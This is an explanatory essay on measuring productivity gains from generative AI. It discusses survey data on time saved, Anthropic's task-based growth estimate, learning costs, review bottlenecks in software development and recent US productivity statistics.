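Multiplying the averages leaves out the last term, the covariance, which is positive if heavier users gain more on each piece of work and negative if they gain less.

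### One hundred workers

Suppose that half of 100 workers don't use AI, 40 use it a little and ten use it a lot.

| Workers | Share of work done with AI | Time saved on that work | Total hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0% | – | 0% |
| 40 | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| 10 | 50% | 50% | 25% |

The average saving is 3.3 per cent, and the ten heavy users account for about three quarters of it. The other 90 save an average of 0.9 per cent.

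Suppose that a researcher knows only the averages. Half the workers use AI, the average user does 18 per cent of her work with it, and the average user saves 26 per cent of the time on that work. Multiplying the three gives an estimated saving of 2.3 per cent, which is almost a third below the true saving. The estimate is too low because the 26 per cent is an average that gives every user equal weight, although the ten heavy users do more than half of all the AI-assisted work.

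Multiplying the averages can also overstate the gain. If the 40 light users saved 50 per cent of the time and the ten heavy users only 20 per cent, the true average would be 3.0 per cent, but multiplying would give 4.0 per cent.

Small samples can also misstate the average saving by chance. METR's first trial had 16 developers. If we drew 16 people at random from a large workforce with this mix, the chance of getting no heavy users would be 0.9 to the power of 16, or about 18.5 per cent. The study would then probably report a saving of about 0.9 per cent. There is also a 7 per cent chance of drawing four or more heavy users, which would put the average saving at around 7 per cent or higher. A larger sample solves this problem, but not if the keenest users refuse to take part, as some did in METR's follow-up.

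An economy's output also depends on how much each hour of work is worth. If the ten heavy users earn twice as much per hour as everyone else, and wages reflect the value of their work, the wage-weighted average saving is 5.3 per cent.

### How many people use AI for the same work

*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed American figures on who uses AI for which tasks. It draws on four survey rounds between August 2025 and May 2026, each covering about 5,000 adults. Workers saw a list of the ten most important tasks for their occupation, ticked the ones they did, and then ticked the ones they regularly used AI for.

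By May 2026, 45 per cent of workers used AI for their jobs. In about 60 per cent of occupations, and for 97 per cent of tasks, fewer than half of workers used it. The highest rate for any task was 61 per cent, for reading documents to gather technical information. Bick and colleagues call this pattern "widespread but shallow".

The task explains only 11 per cent of the variation in whether a worker uses AI for it. Adding age, sex, race and education raises this to 13 per cent, while adding a separate term for each individual raises it to 44 per cent. Some people therefore use AI across most of their work and others hardly at all. But the individual terms also reflect people's occupations and their employers' rules, so the rise from 11 to 44 per cent does not measure skill.

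Bick and colleagues suggest adding up the gains by task:

$$G = \sum_t \omega_t\,a_t\,g_t$$

Here $\omega_t$ is task $t$'s share of all work, $a_t$ is the share of workers who use AI for it, and $g_t$ is the gain for those who do. The formula is correct if $g_t$ is the average gain among actual users, weighted by how much of the work each does.

Experiments usually measure a different gain, the one for people randomly given AI. Their averages are too low for this formula if the people who gain most adopt AI fastest, and too high if novices gain most but use AI least. The second possibility is realistic because the best-known experiments found larger gains for novices, and in a BCG survey that Imas cites, managers use AI at nearly twice the rate of front-line workers. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) points out that researchers rarely estimate directly how gains vary across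 tasks and firms, although economy-wide estimates depend on this variation.

#### Whether using AI leads to more use

Bick and colleagues also tested whether experience with AI leads people to use it for more tasks. Workers perform an average of 4.7 tasks, and current users who had already used AI six months earlier applied it to 0.4 more tasks than newer users did. As in Anthropic's comparison of older and newer accounts, the early users may simply have been keener on AI.

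In a second test, the researchers tried to remove the effect of that enthusiasm by predicting how much each person used AI on her other tasks from how often other people used it for those tasks. When her predicted use on the other tasks was 10 percentage points higher, she was 5 to 7 points more likely to use AI on the remaining task. A similar test suggests that people who take up AI at work become more likely to use it at home.

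All three results are consistent with learning, but the last two are evidence of it only if enthusiasts don't seek out jobs with more tasks that suit AI. The researchers could adjust only for broad occupations, because tasks vary too little among workers in the same detailed occupation. The tests also measure how widely people use AI, not whether they get better at using it.

### From hours saved to productivity

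Survey researchers can avoid the multiplication error by asking each person for their total time saving. Bick, Blandin and Deming do this every quarter in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*. They ask people who used AI for work in the previous week how many more hours the same work would have taken without it, and count everyone else's saving as zero. By this measure, American workers saved 1.41 per cent of all work hours in late 2024 and 2.17 per cent in the second quarter of 2026.

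The researchers then use a standard model of the economy and wage data to convert hours saved into productivity gains. According to the St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025), a saving of 1.4 per cent of hours implied a productivity gain of 1.1 per cent. A later estimate, reported in SmartBrief's *AI productivity is finally hitting the real economy*, put the gain at 1.3 per cent for a saving of 1.6 per cent. The gain is probably smaller than the saving because output also depends on buildings and equipment, which don't increase when people finish sooner. If the gain is still about 0.8 times the saving, the latest saving implies a total gain of about 1.7 per cent since people began using these tools.

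Growth in the number of users seems to account for almost all of the recent increase in time saved. In late 2024, the average user saved 5.4 per cent of their work hours. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that 39.2 per cent of workers had used AI in the previous week in the second quarter of 2026. Dividing the 2.17 per cent saving across all workers by that share gives about 5.5 per cent per user. The comparison is rough, partly because the researchers later revised their 2024 results, but so small a change is surprising given how much the models improved. Newer users may gain less than earlier ones did, which would hide improvement among people who have used AI for longer.

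The questionnaire could also understate large gains. Its highest answer is "more than 4 additional hours", so someone who saved five hours is in the same category as someone who saved 20. In the example, the ten heavy users each save ten hours of a 40-hour week. If a survey counted them as saving five, the average for all 100 workers would fall from 3.3 per cent to about 2.

In late 2024, 20.5 per cent of users reported saving four hours or more. They accounted for about 44 per cent of all the time saved if they averaged five hours each, or about 61 per cent if they averaged ten, counting "an hour or less" as half an hour. Even the lower estimate is a large share for a fifth of users, though it is smaller than the heavy users' share in the invented example.

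#### Do heavier users gain more?

People who use AI more often save more time in total. In the same 2024 survey, 33.5 per cent of those who used AI every day saved at least four hours a week, compared with 11.5 per cent of those who used it on one day. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reports that only about 13 per cent of working-age adults use AI every day.

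Workers in occupations that use AI more tend to save less time per hour of use. Computer and mathematical workers used AI in nearly 12 per cent of their hours and saved 2.5 per cent of their hours, or about 13 minutes per hour of use. Personal service workers used it in 1.3 per cent of their hours and saved 0.4 per cent, or about 18 minutes per hour of use. People may use AI for its most valuable purposes first and then extend it to tasks where it helps less. The cap on reported savings could also produce part of this pattern, because it affects heavy users most. If heavier users also save less per hour of use within occupations, multiplying average hours of use by the average saving per hour would exaggerate the total gain.

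#### Saved time that produces nothing extra

These figures also rest on people's own estimates, and the developers in METR's study believed AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. Even if the estimates were correct, the hours saved would increase output only if people used them productively.

In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, Suh and Oh (2026) surveyed a representative sample of Korean workers and found that AI had reduced working time by 3.8 per cent. Time savings had almost no correlation with changes in output, because workers mainly took the saved time as leisure during the working day. The workers benefit, but an economy's productivity statistics are based on paid hours and output, and neither changes. A skilled user with no reason to do more could save ten hours a week without affecting her employer's output.

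### Anthropic's growth estimate

In a January 2026 report, Anthropic estimated how much Claude could add to annual growth in American labour productivity over the next decade. Its original method gave 1.8 percentage points. Accounting for failed tasks lowered the estimate to 1.2 points with data from chats, and to 1.0 with data from the interface businesses use to build Claude into their own software.

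The calculation starts with Claude's estimates of how long each task takes with and without AI. Anthropic takes the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two times, multiplies it by the task's share of all wages, and adds up the results. This method relies on Hulten's theorem, which says that an improvement in one part of the economy raises total productivity by roughly the size of the improvement times that part's share. Anthropic then assumes that the gain arrives over ten years and that businesses invest in more equipment as productivity rises.

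Suppose report-writing accounts for 1 per cent of all wages, and AI cuts the time for a report from 60 minutes to 10. The work is then six times faster. The natural logarithm of 6 is 1.79, and multiplying it by the 1 per cent wage share gives a productivity gain of about 1.8 per cent. If Claude succeeds at only two thirds of reports, Anthropic multiplies the gain by two thirds, which leaves 1.2 per cent.

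Anthropic makes this adjustment separately for each task before adding up the results. Multiplying the average speedup by the average success rate would exaggerate the benefit, because complex tasks tend to have larger time savings but lower success rates. In the chat data, prompts that take a college education to understand have an average speedup of 12 times, compared with nine times for those that take a high-school education.

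However, the adjustment leaves out the time lost to failures. If a worker spends 10 minutes on a failed report and then writes it by hand, it takes her 70 minutes in total. With a success rate of two thirds, reports would take an average of 30 minutes, so she would be only twice as fast. Their contribution to productivity would then be 0.7 per cent instead of 1.2.

Anthropic notes that its method would be correct if each task consisted of smaller parts and people used AI only on the parts where it works. To do this, users would have to know which parts those are. The developers in METR's study often didn't in early 2025, although better models and more practice may have made those parts easier to identify.

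| Assumptions | Chats | Business interface |
|---|---|---|
| Every task succeeds | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Failed tasks save nothing | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| The same, and slow tasks hold back fast ones | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The figures are percentage points of growth a year. The last row assumes that tasks within a job are complements, meaning that workers can't easily replace one with more of another. For example, a teacher who prepares lessons faster still has to spend the same time in the classroom. If workers could shift freely towards the tasks AI speeds up most, the estimate without failures would rise to between 2.2 and 2.6 points.

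Including rarer tasks can change the estimate by more than all the allowances for failure in the table. Anthropic counted only tasks that appeared at least 200 times in a million conversations, a cutoff it chose because it reproduced the earlier result of 1.8 points. When it included every task that appeared at least 15 times, the estimate rose to about 5 points.

Bick and colleagues add that the approach assumes everyone uses AI for the tasks it suits. If workers used it for only 40 per cent of that work, and saved as much as current users do, the estimate would fall from 1.2 points to about 0.5. Use will probably spread over ten years, and models have improved since Anthropic collected the data in November 2025. The estimate is best understood as what AI could add if everyone did about as well as people already using Claude.

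### Potential and realised gains

Imas regards most experiments as measures of AI's potential. The realised gain depends on who uses AI at work, how much and how well they use it, and what support their employers provide. Imas uses the term "adoption margin" for everything between having access to AI and producing something of value with it.

In the version of Chen and Stratton's study that Imas summarises, which covers 100,000 engineers at 500 software firms, only about half of the engineers had started using AI coding tools 18 months after their employer bought them. Coding activity rose by 8.5 per cent and engineers finished tasks 8.7 per cent faster, with no measurable loss of quality. If the 8.5 per cent is an average over all engineers at these firms and half of them use the tools, coding activity rose by about 17 per cent per user.

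Management seems to affect take-up. When Microsoft gave its sales organisation the Copilot assistant, daily use rose and then collapsed, because staff had no protected time to learn it. Use recovered only after a deliberate change in management. In the BCG survey, 82 per cent of employees with supportive leaders used AI regularly, compared with 41 per cent of those without them. Imas warns that supportive leaders are unlikely to be spread evenly across firms, so the difference may have other causes.

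A study of more than 12,000 European firms by Aldasoro and colleagues offers somewhat stronger evidence. Imas reports that it found adopting AI raised labour productivity by an average of 4 per cent. Each extra percentage point of spending on training was associated with a further 5.9 points of productivity gain, compared with 2.4 points for software and data infrastructure. The data run from 2019 to 2024, so they mostly cover an earlier generation of AI. Firms that spend more on training may also be better managed in other ways.

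The gap between potential and realised gains therefore reflects both poor use of AI and non-use by people who have no access to it, whose employers forbid it or who have never tried it. Training would help some of these non-users, but others need permission or a subscription.

Imas thinks broader adoption could bring AI to the less experienced workers who gain most in experiments, or that people already ahead could keep extending their lead. The steady saving per user in the American survey fits either outcome, because newcomers may be doing as well as earlier users did, or improvement among earlier users may have made up for newcomers who do worse.

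### Time spent learning as an investment

If people need practice to benefit from AI, measured productivity could fall while they learn. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson made this argument in 2021 about major technologies in general. Firms spend time on training, experiments and reorganisation, and this work creates lasting value that national accounts mostly leave out. Measured productivity therefore dips at first and rises later, in a J-shaped curve.

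Suppose a firm's staff produce 100 units of output a year. In the first year with AI, they spend 5 per cent of their time learning to use it, so output falls to 95 and measured productivity falls by 5 per cent. But they have built up knowledge that took five units of forgone output to build. If statisticians counted that knowledge as they count a new machine, measured productivity would not have changed. The next year, the staff stop training and produce 110 units. Measured productivity rises by 16 per cent, which overstates that year's improvement because some of the rise comes from the earlier investment.

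This is realistic because the amounts of time involved are small. A typical user in the 2024 survey saved 2.2 hours of a 40-hour week. If she spent two hours a week trying out prompts and rebuilding her spreadsheets, hardly any of the saving would appear in her output.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson corrected for hidden investment connected with software and computer hardware, and found that total factor productivity (output relative to labour and capital combined) was 15.9 per cent above the official level. Imas cites work by McElheran and colleagues that suggests something similar is happening with AI.

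A weakness of the argument is that it can explain away almost any disappointing result, since low productivity could mean either that people are learning or that the tools don't help. To tell these apart, researchers would have to record how much time people spend learning and check whether those who spend more time learning produce more later.

Time spent learning to use AI is also a poor investment if the knowledge soon goes out of date, as the advice to write "think step by step" did. Skills such as checking output or reorganising a team's work may last longer. An economist who assumed that all AI training stays useful for ten years, as a machine might, would overstate the hidden investment.

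### Whether review and demand matter more than skill

A rival explanation is that most people already use AI well enough to produce more, but something later in the process limits the final output. The best evidence comes from Demirer, Musolff and Yang's study, which followed software developers from 2022 to 2026 as they adopted tools that complete lines of code, then agents that work alongside them, and then agents that work alone.

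| Output after adopting all three kinds of tool | Multiple of the earlier level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Proposed changes (pull requests) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

A release is a version that developers make available to users, so it is much closer to a finished product than a line of code is. Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the stages that people still handle, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to launch. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort in the next. This elasticity measures how easily one input can replace the other, and an elasticity below 1 means that a shortage of one limits the value of the other.

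An elasticity of 0.25 severely limits gains in output. Suppose that finished software depends equally on code and human review, and that review stays the same. Doubling the amount of code would then raise output by 21 per cent, and an unlimited amount would raise it by only 26 per cent.

New releases may not benefit anyone. Demirer and colleagues examined four large marketplaces for apps and browser extensions and found more new products appearing in most of them. Total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them, and the data fit either explanation.

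The study was not randomised. Developers often adopt a tool when they start a big project, which would make the tool look more effective. To reduce this problem, the study matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, and ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI as a check. The drop in gains from lines of code to releases is more reliable than any single figure in the table, because all the figures come from the same developers. Some of this drop may also come from task substitution, as developers write code that was not worth writing before.

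Chen and Stratton's results suggest that demand also affects whether firms produce more software with AI tools. Firms that sell software produced more of it after they adopted the tools, while firms that use software internally, such as retailers and banks, did not. A retailer whose website already works, for example, has little use for twice as many updates.

This is good evidence against blaming weak results mainly on users' prompts. But the amount of review that code needs depends partly on the developer's skill. A developer who specifies a change precisely and tests it before passing it on leaves less for her colleagues to check, while one who submits 17 times as much unchecked code creates the bottleneck. The study can't show how much of the shrinking comes from limited reviewing time and how much from code that needed too much review.

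The effects of skill and organisation also depend on each other. Training a team to produce code faster will achieve little if its reviewers are already overloaded, and hiring reviewers won't help if nobody produces more code. An employer could test this by randomly assigning teams to receive training, more time for review, both or neither. Skill and organisation would be complements if the teams given both improved by more than the sum of the gains from training alone and extra review time alone.

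In other industries, the evidence consists mostly of surveys. Among nearly 6,000 executives in four countries surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues, about 70 per cent said their firms used AI, but over 80 per cent saw no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years. Executives may not know about staff who use AI without telling them and leave work on time as a result. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that American workers sometimes use AI when their firm has not adopted it. It also found that firms with broader use of AI performed better, though successful firms may simply have more money to spend on it.

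### The newest national figures

American productivity has grown fairly quickly while AI has spread. In February 2026, Erik Brynjolfsson estimated growth of about 2.7 per cent for 2025, nearly twice the average of the previous decade, and argued that the later, rising part of the J-curve had begun. The following month Jason Furman, an economist who had been sceptical, agreed that AI may be contributing. By his figures, productivity grew by an average of 2.2 per cent a year from the end of 2019 to the end of 2025, the best such period since 1973 apart from the dotcom boom.

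The newest figures show no further acceleration. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gives growth of 2.1 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports a higher number from the same agency, but the 3.6 per cent is one quarter's growth of about 0.9 per cent expressed as an annual rate. Together, the 2.1 and 3.6 per cent figures imply annual growth of only about 1.6 per cent over the previous three quarters.

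The survey of hours saved allows a rough estimate of how much of this growth AI could explain. Savings rose from 1.81 per cent of hours in the second quarter of 2025 to 2.17 per cent a year later. With the same ratio of 0.8 between hours and productivity, that increase would add about 0.3 percentage points to growth over the year. The figure could be higher if heavy users save far more than the survey's top category records, or close to zero if most people take the saved time as leisure. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, estimated AI's contribution to total factor productivity growth in 2025 at 0.01 points.

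A contribution of 0.3 points would be valuable if it continued for years, but it is hard to detect because productivity growth varies so much. Annual growth slowed from 2.8 per cent at the end of 2025, by Furman's figures, to 2.1 per cent three quarters later, a change more than twice as large.
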